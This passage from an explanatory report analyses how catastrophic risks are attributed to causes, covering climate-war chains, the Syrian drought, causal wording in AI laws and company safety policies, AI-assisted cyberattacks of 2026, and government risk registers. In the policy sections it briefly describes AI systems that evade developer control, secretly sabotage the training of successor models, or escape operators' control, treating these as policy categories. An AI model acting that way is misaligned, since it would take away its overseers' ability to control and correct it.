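The last step is a failed response to climate change. For example, governments might cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If a war or a pandemic then stopped the spraying, the warming it had held back would arrive within years instead of decades. Arnscheidt and colleagues call this a latent risk, one that stays dormant until circumstances change.

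Their framework separates hazards, which are roughly what this reference calls triggers, from vulnerability, and both from amplification, the process by which a society turns a shock into something much worse. They think most lists of global risks are really lists of hazards, and they would rather people spoke of a single overall risk to which many things contribute. World trade, for instance, helps a country through one bad harvest but can spread a large failure everywhere. They compare it to tying together 100 ladders that lean against a wall, which makes each ladder much less likely to fall but means that if any fall, they all do.

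Kemp illustrates the point with a story set in 2075, after 4°C of warming. A hurricane hits New York, and NATO starts spraying particles to cool the planet. This raises international tensions, a nuclear war breaks out, and the nuclear winter that follows ends the spraying. The survivors then face rapid warming and new diseases from displaced wildlife. They also face a modified smallpox virus that escaped from a laboratory during an evacuation, and the last human dies malnourished and scarred by smallpox.

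This extinction would probably be classed under pandemics if sorted by trigger. Under the but-for test, it could be classed under climate change, nuclear war or the laboratory. It could even be classed under AI, because machine learning had raised energy demand and spread disinformation before the war. Kemp concludes that no single hazard is an existential risk, and that it is misleading to ask whether climate change is one.

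A similar complaint appears in *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, the script of a conference talk. The speaker imagines a deadly pandemic that spreads through world trade. Governments cut transport to stop it, and the cuts combine with climate change to cause famines. If civilization collapses only because the pandemic and climate change both happened, it makes little sense to ask which was the direct risk. Attributable shares work in this case, since each would have a share of 100%. They would be much harder to estimate for Kemp's story, where each event changes the odds of several others.

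The story also shows how little anyone knows about the size of the risk. Each extra event makes that particular sequence less likely, and Kemp gives no probability for it. He says nobody knows whether ecological damage could lead to human extinction.

### The case for a small indirect risk

Halstead's best guess is that the indirect risk of an existential catastrophe from climate change is about 1 in 100,000, and he struggles to get the estimate above 1 in 1,000. He admits that there is essentially no research on many of the quantities in his model. He thinks the most likely route is that warming damages farming, which leads to civil conflict and then to war between countries. Only a war between major powers would be likely to threaten humanity's future, so most of his argument is about whether climate change could start one.

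The full report, What We Owe the Future's *Climate Change Longtermism* (2023), looks for evidence on each possible link. Water is the weakest. The only recorded war purely over water was fought 4,500 years ago between two Mesopotamian cities, while countries signed more than 3,600 water treaties between the years 805 and 1984. An Israeli military planner said that fighting over water makes no sense because the cost of one week of war would pay for five desalination plants.

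The evidence that hard times cause wars is also weak. Between 1495 and 1975 the most severe wars broke out in periods of economic growth, perhaps because governments could better afford them.

Two other links have better support. One study found that a civil war in either of two countries makes a military dispute between them 50–80% more likely. Another estimated that an extra 100,000 refugees raise the chance of such a dispute between typical neighbours from about 1.2% to a little over 2%. But these disputes include threats and displays of force, and most fall well short of war. And most people who move because of the weather stay in their own country and return home fairly soon.

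Halstead then goes through the most dangerous rivalries. In August 2022, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a war between the United States and China before 2035 at 16%. The main reasons for such a war would be Taiwan and China's growing power, and he finds it hard to see how warming would affect either much. Climate change could matter more between India and Pakistan, where about 40% of workers are in farming, but he expects it to be a small factor there too. If 4°C of warming would cost each country 40% of its income, and the chance of that much warming is 5%, the expected loss is 2%. He expects income per person in both countries to grow many times over by 2100.

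That last calculation is not reassuring, because war is most likely in the worst cases, which an average doesn't show. If a 40% loss made war much more likely, a 5% chance of that loss would matter far more than a certain loss of 2%.

Halstead's best guess for the indirect risk from climate change, 1 in 100,000, also seems low beside Ord's estimate that great-power war, including cold war, adds about 1.7 percentage points to existential risk. If both figures were right, climate change would account for less than a thousandth of the risk from war. For the indirect risk to reach 1 in 1,000, the top of Halstead's range, climate change would have to account for about 6%, which seems plausible given a century of rising heat in South Asia. Unless Ord's figure is far too high, the top of Halstead's range is easier to defend than his best guess.

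These are the main estimates so far.

| What the estimate covers | Chance |
|---|---|
| Halstead: extinction from direct effects, over all time | About 0.001% at most |
| Halstead: existential catastrophe from indirect effects | 0.001%, and hard to get above 0.1% |
| Ord: the climate row of his table | 0.1% |
| Ord: climate change as a risk factor | 0.1–1% |
| Metaculus: climate change or geoengineering as the main cause of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 | About 2% |

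The highest figure is 2,000 times the lowest, but the figures are for different outcomes. A famine that killed a billion people would count only in the bottom row if the survivors recovered. Kemp and colleagues mostly use thresholds of 10% and 25% of the world's population, so they could be right that climate change might cause a global catastrophe even if Halstead is right that it almost certainly won't end humanity's future.

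### A published reply to *Climate Endgame*

In *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie agreed that researchers should study catastrophic scenarios but denied that researchers neglect them. They found that about half of the mentions of emissions scenarios in recent climate impact reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, were of the highest scenarios, which many experts now think implausible. They also objected that Kemp and colleagues had relied on a scenario in which the world burns a lot of coal in 2100 and has no climate policy.

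Burgess and colleagues think a more realistic high scenario would bring 2.1–3.5°C of warming by 2100. Economists' estimates of the resulting damage range from about 2% to 15% of the world's income, and average income would still more than double in most countries. Burgess and colleagues add that fear of catastrophe can itself do harm. Predictions in the 1960s and 1970s of disastrous overpopulation contributed to forced sterilizations and to China's one-child policy.

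Kemp, Xu and colleagues said in *Reply to Burgess et al* that counting mentions of high-emission scenarios is a poor way to measure how much research there is on catastrophe. This is a fair point, because a study can assume 5°C of warming and still cover only rice yields, not how governments would respond if the crop failed.

Burgess and colleagues have the better case on temperature. The estimate of 2 billion people living in extreme heat depends on the scenario they criticize, and the 86% chance of a bad maize harvest applies only at 4°C. Their economic figures are less helpful on the main question because such models leave out indirect effects such as war, as Halstead says of the models he trusts most. A forecast that people will be richer in 2100 therefore depends partly on no such war happening.

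### Drought and the uprising in Syria

Syria is the best-known case in which researchers have tried to trace a war back to warming. In *Climate Change in the Fertile Crescent and Implications of the Recent Syrian Drought*, Kelley and colleagues (2015) proposed that warming had made the drought of 2007–10 more likely. In their account, the drought ruined harvests and drove as many as 1.5 million people from the countryside to the edges of cities, which had already taken in many refugees from Iraq. The crowding and unemployment there, they argued, added to the unrest that became the uprising of 2011.

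Their evidence was strongest on the first link, between climate change and the drought, which was the worst in the instrumental record. They separated natural variation in rainfall from a long-term drying trend, for which they could find no natural cause and which matched what climate models predict from greenhouse gases. They estimated that the trend had made a three-year drought this severe two to three times as likely. They did not claim that the drought alone caused the war, and they also blamed bad government and years of wasteful farming policy.

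Selby and colleagues (2017), in *Climate Change and the Syrian Civil War Revisited*, disputed all three links. They found no clear and reliable evidence that human-caused climate change had contributed to the drought. They thought the drought had displaced far fewer than 1.5 million people, and that 40,000–60,000 families was more likely. Many of those who moved had other reasons, since the government had cut fuel and fertilizer subsidies in the same years. They also found no solid evidence that migrants from the drought had played a part in starting the uprising. Kelley and colleagues replied that climate was still one contributing factor.

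The last link looks the weakest. Tunisia, Egypt and Libya had uprisings at about the same time, and Syria's drought didn't cause those, so Syria might well have had one without the drought. The drought could still have made the uprising larger or brought it on sooner, but nobody has shown that it did. On the second link, the two sides agree that some families left because of the drought but disagree about how many. The first link is the only one that scientists have a standard way to test.

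### How much of a drought belongs to warming

Scientists who study weather attribution compare the chance of an extreme event in today's climate with its chance in a climate without human influence. They then calculate the share of today's chance that is attributable to warming. If a drought has a 1 in 50 chance each year today and would have had a 1 in 100 chance without warming, the share is 50%. Kelley and colleagues' "two to three times as likely" is equivalent to a share of 50–67%.

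To calculate how much climate change has altered the likelihood of an event, researchers first define the event, for example as rainfall below a certain level over three winters in a particular region. They estimate how often it happens now from weather records and from climate models, after checking that the models reproduce past weather. Then they run the models again without human greenhouse gases, or use statistics to remove the effect of warming from the records. In an early example, *Human Contribution to the European Heatwave of 2003* (2004), Stott, Stone and Allen were more than 90% confident that human influence had at least doubled the chance of a European summer hotter than any recorded from 1851 to 2002.

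The share attributed to climate change depends on how researchers define the event. A drought that was extreme in one province may look ordinary across a whole region, and a single dry winter may have a different share from three in a row. The share describes a type of event, so 50% doesn't mean that half of one particular drought was natural. Droughts are also harder to attribute than heatwaves, because rainfall varies so much from year to year and models simulate it less well than temperature.

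Attributing a war to climate change is even harder than attributing extreme weather to it. The same physical laws apply with and without added greenhouse gases, so a climate model can simulate thousands of years of weather under each condition. Nobody has a comparable model of Syrian politics, or a record of many countries like Syria, some with a drought and some without. People also respond to what they expect to happen. A government that foresees a bad harvest can import grain or raise subsidies, and the same drought may then lead to no unrest.

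### Three uncertain links

Suppose someone is 80% sure that warming contributed to the Syrian drought. If it did, they think there is a 50% chance that the extra drought caused large-scale migration, and if so, a 40% chance that the migration helped cause the uprising. The chance that all three links hold is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 16%, so the chain is probably wrong even though each link sounds fairly plausible. A fourth link with a 50% chance would reduce the figure to 8%.

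This is a good reason to doubt any particular story about how warming leads to disaster, including Kemp's, but a weaker reason to doubt that warming contributes at all, because the drought could also have contributed to the uprising through food prices or anger at the government's response. Suppose there are three such routes, each independent of the others and each with the same 20% chance of being real if warming contributed to the drought. The chance that at least one is real is then 0.8 × (1 − 0.8³), or about 39%. Halstead and his critics disagree partly about how many such routes exist. He asks for each one to be spelled out, while they think the world is too complicated for anyone to list them all.

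Even if every link in the chain is real, the effect usually shrinks with each one. These invented figures assume that each event affects only the next.

| Link | Chance without the earlier cause | Chance with it |
|---|---|---|
| Warming makes a severe drought more likely | 10% | 20% |
| A severe drought makes mass migration more likely | 10% | 30% |
| Mass migration makes an uprising more likely | 5% | 10% |

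In this example, warming raises the chance of mass migration from 12% to 14% and the chance of an uprising from 5.6% to 5.7%. It is responsible for half the risk of drought but less than 2% of the risk of an uprising, because most uprisings would happen even without a drought or mass migration.

The answer is different for an uprising that actually followed a drought and mass migration. On these figures, there is a 1 in 2 chance that the drought would not have happened without warming. Without the drought, there is a 2 in 3 chance that there would have been no mass migration, and without the migration, a 1 in 2 chance that there would have been no uprising. The product is a 1 in 6 chance that this uprising would not have happened without warming, assuming that none of the three causes ever prevents the next event. So a historian of the uprising could reasonably give warming much more weight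 than a forecaster estimating the risk of the next one.

Researchers can estimate the effect of heat on conflict directly, without multiplying estimates for each link between them, by comparing how often conflicts break out in hotter and cooler years. The best-known analysis of such studies implies that 2°C of warming would raise the risk of civil conflict by about 50%, so a third of the resulting risk would be attributable to warming. What We Owe the Future gives Halstead's view that the 50% figure is too high by a factor of two or more, partly because the data come mainly from Africa. That would still leave an attributable share of up to 20%. Hot years are an imperfect guide to a permanently hotter climate, to which people have time to adapt. The method also cannot show whether warming caused the war in Syria, but estimating how much warming adds to the risk of future civil wars does not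 require knowing that.

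## The causal wording of AI laws and company safety policies

Scientists can estimate how much warming adds to the risk of war without settling what caused any particular war. The people who write AI laws and company safety policies have less freedom to leave causation unsettled, because an AI company has to decide in advance which dangers to test for and, after a disaster, whether to report it as involving its AI. Both decisions can depend on a few words about causation, such as "directly caused" or "materially contribute".

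The companies' wording predates the wording of the laws. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company safety frameworks served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

### Anthropic's two definitions

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) defined catastrophic risks as large-scale devastation that is "directly caused by an AI model and wouldn't have occurred without it". Its examples of that scale were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

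The second half of the definition is a strict but-for test, and the word "directly" narrows it further. In a footnote, Anthropic excluded "broader societal processes where AI may play an indirect role", which it called important but outside the policy's scope. A nuclear war that grew out of an AI race would therefore not count, even if it would never have happened without the race.

But "directly" can't have meant that AI had to be the trigger. One of the policy's two main sources of risk was misuse, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, where a person acts between the model's advice and the deaths. The definition also did not match the test for when a model needed stricter safeguards. A model reached the next safety level if access to it would substantially increase the risk of deliberate catastrophe, for example by lowering costs. A model could therefore move up a level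 by making an attack cheaper, even though the definition would not count that attack as an AI catastrophe if the attackers would have carried it out anyway.

Anthropic measured this increase against what people could already do with search engines and textbooks. It left other companies' language models out of the baseline, reasoning that a rival's dangerous model does not make it acceptable to release another. So if two models could each have helped the same attacker, neither is excused because the other was available.

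In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) criticized the definition for leaving out indirect and contributing causes. Her examples included an international AI arms race, misinformation that gradually destroys trust in democratic institutions, and AI's energy use worsening climate change. She also objected that the definition applied to one model at a time. Several models could each be below the danger threshold but exceed it together, and an attacker could combine models that had each passed their safety tests.

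She suggested building simulators of interactions between models and of long causal chains, but conceded that predicting distant effects is enormously complex. Her point about several models is easier for a company to act on, because the company can test its model in combination with others, but no test of a model will show how much its release would speed up an arms race.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, defines "catastrophic risk" without a causal test. It uses the term in its "plain meaning", for the worst harm that advanced AI might do, such as threats to humanity's existence and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". The causal wording is now in the separate thresholds. For chemical and biological weapons, a developer should be able to argue that using or stealing its models will not make people "significantly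 more likely to cause catastrophic harm". This threshold tests for increased probability, the test that also worked best for deciding whether a war or collapse belongs on a list of AI's contributions.

Another threshold applies much earlier in the chain of events, to AI systems whose sabotage could greatly and permanently raise the chance of "a later global catastrophe". A system that secretly tampered with the training of its successors could meet this description years before anyone died.

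These changes address part of Kasirzadeh's criticism, but the new definition is vaguer, with no figures for deaths or damage. Its examples suggest a higher bar than thousands of deaths. None of the four thresholds covers a slow decline in public trust, and none is specifically about cyberattacks, which the 2023 policy named as a form of misuse.

Anthropic has also changed its policy so that it can justify going ahead with a model partly by arguing that other developers' models pose much of the same risk anyway. If that argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the decision, and the company has promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. Its reason is that the least careful developers would set the pace if a careful one paused alone. That may be true, but if every developer argues this way, each can say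 that its own model makes little difference even though together they create the whole risk, like the 20 people pushing the bus.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a similar scale of harm to Anthropic's first policy: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To be on the list of dangers that OpenAI tracks most closely, a harm must be "net new", meaning that the same kind of attacker could not have caused it at the same scale and cost with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI. A cheaper version of an old attack can therefore count as net new. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, which leaves out most slow damage.

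The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is based on the extra harm expected from a model. For biological weapons and cyberattacks, a model reaches a critical level if its help to attackers would add to the expected harm on a severe scale. Another level, for models that can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, might cover part of a slow decline.

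Like OpenAI's comparison with 2021, Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons uses a fixed baseline, in this case a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date is useful because the baseline doesn't move as AI improves. If companies compared each model with the one before, every increase in risk could look small even when the total was large.

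### California and New York

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the act, gives the definition. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model "will materially contribute to" the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise "from a single incident" in which the model does one of three things:

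- gives "expert-level assistance" with the "creation or release" of a nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evades the control of its developer or user.

"Materially contribute" is the broadest phrase in the definition. The act does not explain the phrase, but the wording plainly allows for several causes, so AI need not be the dominant cause that English judges look for in insurance cases. AI may not even have to pass the but-for test, since something can contribute to a harm that would have happened anyway.

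The rest of the definition removes much of that breadth. "Foreseeable" excludes chains of events that nobody could have expected. "Single incident" excludes damage that builds up over years, as well as a thousand small attacks that together cost billions. The list excludes every other way a model might contribute, such as giving a government bad advice. The act also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a model trained with fewer could do the same damage without being covered.

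Two of the exceptions matter for causation. A developer doesn't have to count information that the public could already get in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). The exception can therefore cover information available through a search engine, but not information available only from a rival's chatbot. Anthropic made the same choice in 2023. The act also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity. A California State Assembly committee's analysis lists narrower definitions and added exemptions among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns.

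Anthropic says it deals with definitions like California's in separate documents, and it has published a compliance framework for SB 53. It therefore works with at least two meanings of "catastrophic risk".

New York began with a different approach. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, covered harm "caused or materially enabled by" a large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model. It had an explicit rule for harm done by an "intervening human actor". The developer's activities counted as a cause only if

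- they were a "substantial factor" in the harm;
- the person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of them;
- a different design, better security or other safety measures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

This resembles the reasoning about the driver who leaves a car unlocked in New York, but the word "probable" makes it harder to apply to AI. Hardly any user is likely to attempt mass murder, but it may be quite likely that someone among hundreds of millions of users will. The rule did not specify whether to judge the probability for one user or for all of them.

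When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments, effective 1 January 2027, that bring it into line with California's law. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, defines catastrophic risk almost exactly as California's does. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law.

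The amended definitions have no rule on intervening human actors. A large developer can still argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm, but the act does not explain how to judge that argument. Human involvement still affects whether an event counts, through the list of three things a model can do. The event can count if a person uses a model's expert help to release a pathogen, but probably not if a person directs a model in a cyberattack, because the model then had meaningful human oversight.

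Dropping the rule made less difference than it might seem, because the amended act also dropped the heaviest duty, which barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act mostly requires developers to publish documents and report incidents. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Neither version gives victims a right to sue under it.

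### The European Union's "serious incident"

The EU's AI Act has the loosest causal wording of these texts. It defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to" a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

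The word "indirectly" covers cases where a person acts on an AI system's output. If a system that analyses medical scans misses a tumour, the harm comes through the doctor's decision not to treat it. One death is enough, which is a far lower threshold than in the American laws. But there must be an incident or malfunction, and the act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

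### Four events under each text

The table assumes that each event does enough damage to meet the text's threshold. In the first, an AI model gives expert help to a killer who could not have got it elsewhere. In the second, a military AI system wrongly reports incoming missiles, and a president launches a real attack. In the third, many AI systems weaken public institutions over a decade, an accumulative risk of the kind Kasirzadeh has described elsewhere. In the last, criminals use AI to carry out a familiar kind of cyberattack at a fraction of the usual cost.

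| Text | Pathogen release with AI's help | False AI warning, then war | Slow institutional decline | Cyberattack that AI made cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Yes | Unclear | No | Only if it would not have happened without the model |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Yes | Severe enough, but no threshold fits | Possibly, but no threshold fits | No separate threshold |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Yes | No | Probably not | Yes |
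| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Yes | No | Partly, as manipulation | Yes |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Yes | No for a US government system, arguable for others | No | Only if the AI had no meaningful human oversight |
| RAISE Act as first passed | Yes, if the developer could have foreseen and prevented it | Probably not | No | Only if the AI had no meaningful human intervention |
| EU AI Act | Probably | No, if the system is purely military | Only where a particular incident stands out | Probably |

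All the texts cover, or probably cover, the pathogen case. Their drafters had this case most clearly in mind, and the AI's contribution comes shortly before the harm.

The laws and policies cover the false warning much less well, although it could kill far more people. Anthropic's 2023 policy was designed around misuse and autonomous AI, and an accidental error by a warning system is neither. California's list includes expert help with the "release" of a nuclear weapon, and a lawyer could argue that a foreign military's warning system gave such help. An American system would fall under the exception for lawful federal activity. New York's original act covered the "use" of a nuclear weapon, but the launch also had to be a probable consequence of the developer's activities, and in the earlier example leaders launched after only 3 in 100 false alarms.

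There are reasons to leave the military out of these laws, since a state legislature has little say over how the federal government runs its nuclear forces, and EU countries keep control of their own defence. But a reader who took "catastrophic risk" in these laws to mean all catastrophic risk from AI would miss one of the most dangerous chains of events.

### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

Real AI-assisted attacks have tested the last column of the table. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw "a marked rise" in such attacks from September. Attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency called the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and said that good security practice would have stopped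 nearly all the attacks it had seen.

AI can increase the number of attacks by lowering their cost, even when the attacks are "not novel" and people could have carried out any one of them without it. Suppose a gang can break into 10 companies a month by hand and 40 with AI. The gang could have managed each kind of break-in before, but 30 of the 40 would not have happened without AI. AI's share is therefore 75%, even though nobody could say which 30 companies would have been spared.

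A similar calculation is possible for Japan. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. At October's rate, a full month would bring about 1,600 reports, at least eight times the spring figure. If AI caused the whole increase, it would account for at least 88% of that month's reports.

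That is far from certain, because AI is only the suspected tool in many of the breaches. One flaw in widely used software can expose hundreds of organizations at once, and news of a wave of attacks may lead more of them to check their systems and report what they find. But some attackers were presumably already using AI in the spring, so spring is not an AI-free baseline. Like excess deaths after a hurricane, the 88% figure measures the size of the rise but not its cause.

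Better evidence would have to show what attackers would have done without AI. AI companies can search their records for accounts linked to known breaches, which would help when attackers used resold access but not when they ran open models on their own computers. Investigators may also find traces of AI in the attackers' code. Both kinds of evidence show that attackers used AI, but not that they needed it.

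Researchers could get closer to an answer by giving AI to some professional security testers and not to others, as in the trials of uplift in biology, and counting how many practice networks each group breaks into in a week. This would measure how much faster one attacker becomes, but not how many people take up hacking because it has become easy. The best evidence for that might come from sudden changes in access. If a company closed a reseller's accounts and attacks by the reseller's customers fell sharply, AI was probably making a large difference. If the attacks continued, the customers might not have needed AI, or they might have switched to another model.

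Poor security also has a share, close to 100% by the British agency's account. This doesn't reduce AI's share, because the two overlap.

Few of these attacks would count under California's definition, whatever AI's true share in them. People were directing them, some of the cheap open models may be too small to qualify, and a single breach rarely does $1 billion of damage. A thousand breaches costing $5 million each would do $5 billion of damage, but none would count as a catastrophic incident. The European definition fits better because it sets no dollar minimum and covers any attack that seriously and irreversibly disrupts a power grid or another critical service. Somebody would still have to connect the attack to a particular AI system.

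### How broad the wording should be

The argument for narrow wording is that it gives developers clear duties. A developer can test whether its model helps people make a pathogen, but it can't test for every harm the model might indirectly contribute to. Hochul raised this kind of objection in her complaint about specificity. Broad wording also covers more harms as AI spreads.

Narrow wording also protects developers from being held liable for other people's crimes. New York's original rule on intervening human actors was a reasonable attempt at this. When a criminal used a model to cause harm, the rule attributed the harm to the developer only if the developer could have foreseen the crime and done something about it.

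The case for broad wording is that narrow definitions leave significant gaps. California's definition leaves out slow institutional decline, most of the autumn's cyberattacks, and an American false warning that leads to war. Kasirzadeh adds that companies have a reason to exploit definitions. For example, a company might argue for a higher death threshold so that its model falls into a lower risk level with weaker safeguards.

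The effect of a definition depends largely on what follows when an event or a risk meets it. In 2023 Anthropic defined catastrophe narrowly and promised to pause the development of more powerful models if it could not meet its own safety requirements in time. Its 2026 policy has a broader definition, but the company says it cannot commit on its own to the full set of safeguards it recommends for the industry. New York dropped its rule on intervening humans at the same time as its ban on deploying dangerous models. The EU uses the phrase "directly or indirectly" to define the events that companies must report, and reporting an event is not an admission of fault.

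This pattern makes sense because an unnecessary report wastes some staff time, while an unnecessary ban can keep a useful product off the market. Broad wording is probably best for reports, and narrower wording for bans, fines and compensation. The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems come close to this for reporting, since they require a company to report an incident once it finds a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link.

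California uses much the same definition for reporting as for risk assessment. Developers must also report a few lesser events, such as a loss of control that injures someone, but they need not report a series of smaller harms that add up to a large one. The state could require developers to report related attacks together and to report cases where they only suspect their model played a part. It may soon have an opportunity to make these changes. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend, among other things, ways to expand incident reporting.

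## Budgets and risk registers sorted by cause

Governments keep lists of dangers to help officials decide which emergencies to prepare for. If the list is sorted by sudden event, a danger that makes many events more likely may have no entry of its own. That affects what officials plan for, but it is harder to establish whether it also affects what they spend.

### Britain's two lists

The UK government published the latest edition of its risk register, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), on 14 July 2026. It is the public version of an internal assessment of the most serious risks to the country. The government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) counts 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios, and places risks on a grid by likelihood and impact. The register mainly covers "acute" risks, which are sudden events such as floods and terrorist attacks that need an emergency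 response.

The UK government lists "chronic" risks, which do their damage gradually over many years, separately. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 of them, including climate change, antimicrobial resistance and AI. Digital Watch's *UK officially labels AI as chronic risk* reports that AI already had this label in 2023. The government said in that year's register that it had left chronic risks out to make the register more useful to emergency planners.

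Chronic risks are not on the grid, because the government thinks scores based on probability work less well for slow and widespread problems. As a result, readers can't look up whether the government considers AI a bigger danger than a pandemic.

The two lists are connected because the people responsible for each acute risk have to show how chronic risks such as AI and climate change make it worse. According to the chronic list, for example, AI could help someone design a biological weapon or carry out a more sophisticated cyber attack. Defence Online (2026) likewise describes AI as speeding up the spread of cyber attacks, in its account of the seven risks the government added in 2026. The two lists resemble the two ledgers of the Global Burden of Disease study, except that the chronic list has no numbers.

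The grid can hide even a large contribution from AI because its likelihood bands are wide. One runs from 1% to 5%, and the next from 5% to 25%. If AI doubled the chance of an attack from 2% to 4%, the attack would stay in the same band. The war in the running example would also stay in one band, although the AI race raises its risk from 1% to 4%. A column giving the estimated increase from each chronic risk would solve this problem.

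The cause of an event can also change its position on the grid. The government estimates the likelihood of malicious events over two years and of other events over five, because malicious threats change faster. A steady risk of 4% every two years is about 10% over five. If hackers were that likely to cut off a region's water, the attack would go in the 1–5% band, while an equally likely accident with the same effects would go in the 5–25% band. Comparing the two entries requires converting them to the same period first.

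AI is hard to classify as either a sudden or a slow risk because it can cause both kinds of harm. Job losses may build up over decades, while an AI system could escape its operators' control in an afternoon. Someone asked in Parliament whether the next register would include such loss-of-control scenarios. Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the 2025 register mentioned AI as a chronic risk and that the science department had its own AI risk register. None of the seven risks added five months later is a loss-of-control scenario.

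A sudden loss of control over AI meets the government's own definition of an acute risk. The science department's register assigns responsibility for the danger, but a loss of control could disrupt power or hospitals, which that department does not run. The national register is for the people who would have to keep those services going. It would be better to split AI's entry, leaving the slow effects on the chronic list and putting at least one sudden scenario on the acute list.

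The register already works well for some chains of events. One of its acute risks is a nuclear miscalculation that does not involve the UK or its allies. A war between two other countries that began with a false warning from an AI system would presumably be filed under that risk, and Britain would need much the same emergency plan whether or not the faulty system used AI.

The chronic analysis also maps which risks make others worse. The weakness of international institutions directly affects more risks and vulnerabilities than anything else on the map, and hostile states have the most connections in total. For risks at the end of a chain, the UK government recommends reducing "risks higher up the chain" and coordinating departments. That is sensible, but the number of connections is a poor guide to where to start, because it treats weak and strong links equally and depends on how finely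 the compilers divided the list. If they had split cyber attacks into five kinds, every risk that contributes to cyber attacks would have gained four connections.

### Six hazards in an American assessment

In 2022 the US Congress required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk. Their departments commissioned it from a research centre run by RAND, a policy research organization. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers six dangers: AI, asteroids and comets, severe climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes.

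They treat AI as different in kind from the other five because it has "no inherent kinetic or physical effect", and they compare it to petrol poured on a fire. In their view, AI mainly amplifies dangers that come from human decisions, either when people use it to do harm or when it fails in ways that are hard to detect and correct.

They did consider AI taking control from humanity, and found no compelling evidence that this could happen within 30 years. AI has advanced so much since 2024 that this judgement needs revisiting. They gave no probability of their own for an AI catastrophe because they thought the uncertainty was too great. They had the same difficulty with nuclear war, where published estimates of the probability this century ranged from negligible to more than 80%.

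One of their tables lists possible measures against each danger, sorted by whether they make the event less likely, interrupt the way it leads to harm, reduce its effects, or help with response and recovery. For AI, the entry under response and recovery is "not applicable", on the grounds that nobody knows which of many paths a catastrophe would take.

That entry is hard to reconcile with the rest of the assessment. If AI mostly amplifies nuclear war and pandemics, the response to an AI catastrophe will mostly be the response to a nuclear war or a pandemic. The same table lists suggestions for both, including stockpiles of food and medical supplies after a war and faster development of drugs and vaccines in a pandemic. The gap appears only because AI has its own column. An official in charge of AI who read only that column would conclude that nothing useful could be done once a catastrophe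 had begun.

The table also divides the value of food reserves among several risks, as lists sorted by trigger do. The reserves appear as a stockpile under nuclear war, as "replacement resources to sustain populations" under supervolcanoes, and perhaps as part of "resilience" under asteroids.

Willis and colleagues recommend more research where the evidence about a danger is poor, and detailed plans where it is good enough to support them. The recommendation for a false warning caused by AI therefore depends on whether it is classified as an AI risk or a nuclear war risk. If it is an AI risk, the recommendation is more research, because they found little evidence of any kind about AI. If it is a nuclear war risk, governments could start planning for it now, because the direct effects of nuclear war are well understood.

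The United Nations' disaster office and its partners reached a similar view of AI by another method. For *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), experts considered which of 302 listed hazards could grow into a global catastrophe and identified ten, including pandemics, nuclear winter, international armed conflict and antimicrobial resistance. The list did not seem to include AI. Stauffer and colleagues added AI and climate change separately, as processes that can create or amplify other hazards. Antimicrobial resistance is therefore a hazard on the UN's list but a chronic risk on Britain's, and the UN treats armed conflict as a hazard while Ord treats it as a risk factor.

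All three official bodies treat AI mainly as something that makes other dangers worse, whereas Ord's table ranks it as the largest danger in its own right. Both descriptions could be true, but an official list that includes AI only for its effect on other dangers has no obvious place for a catastrophe that an AI system causes by itself.

### Whether a heading moves money

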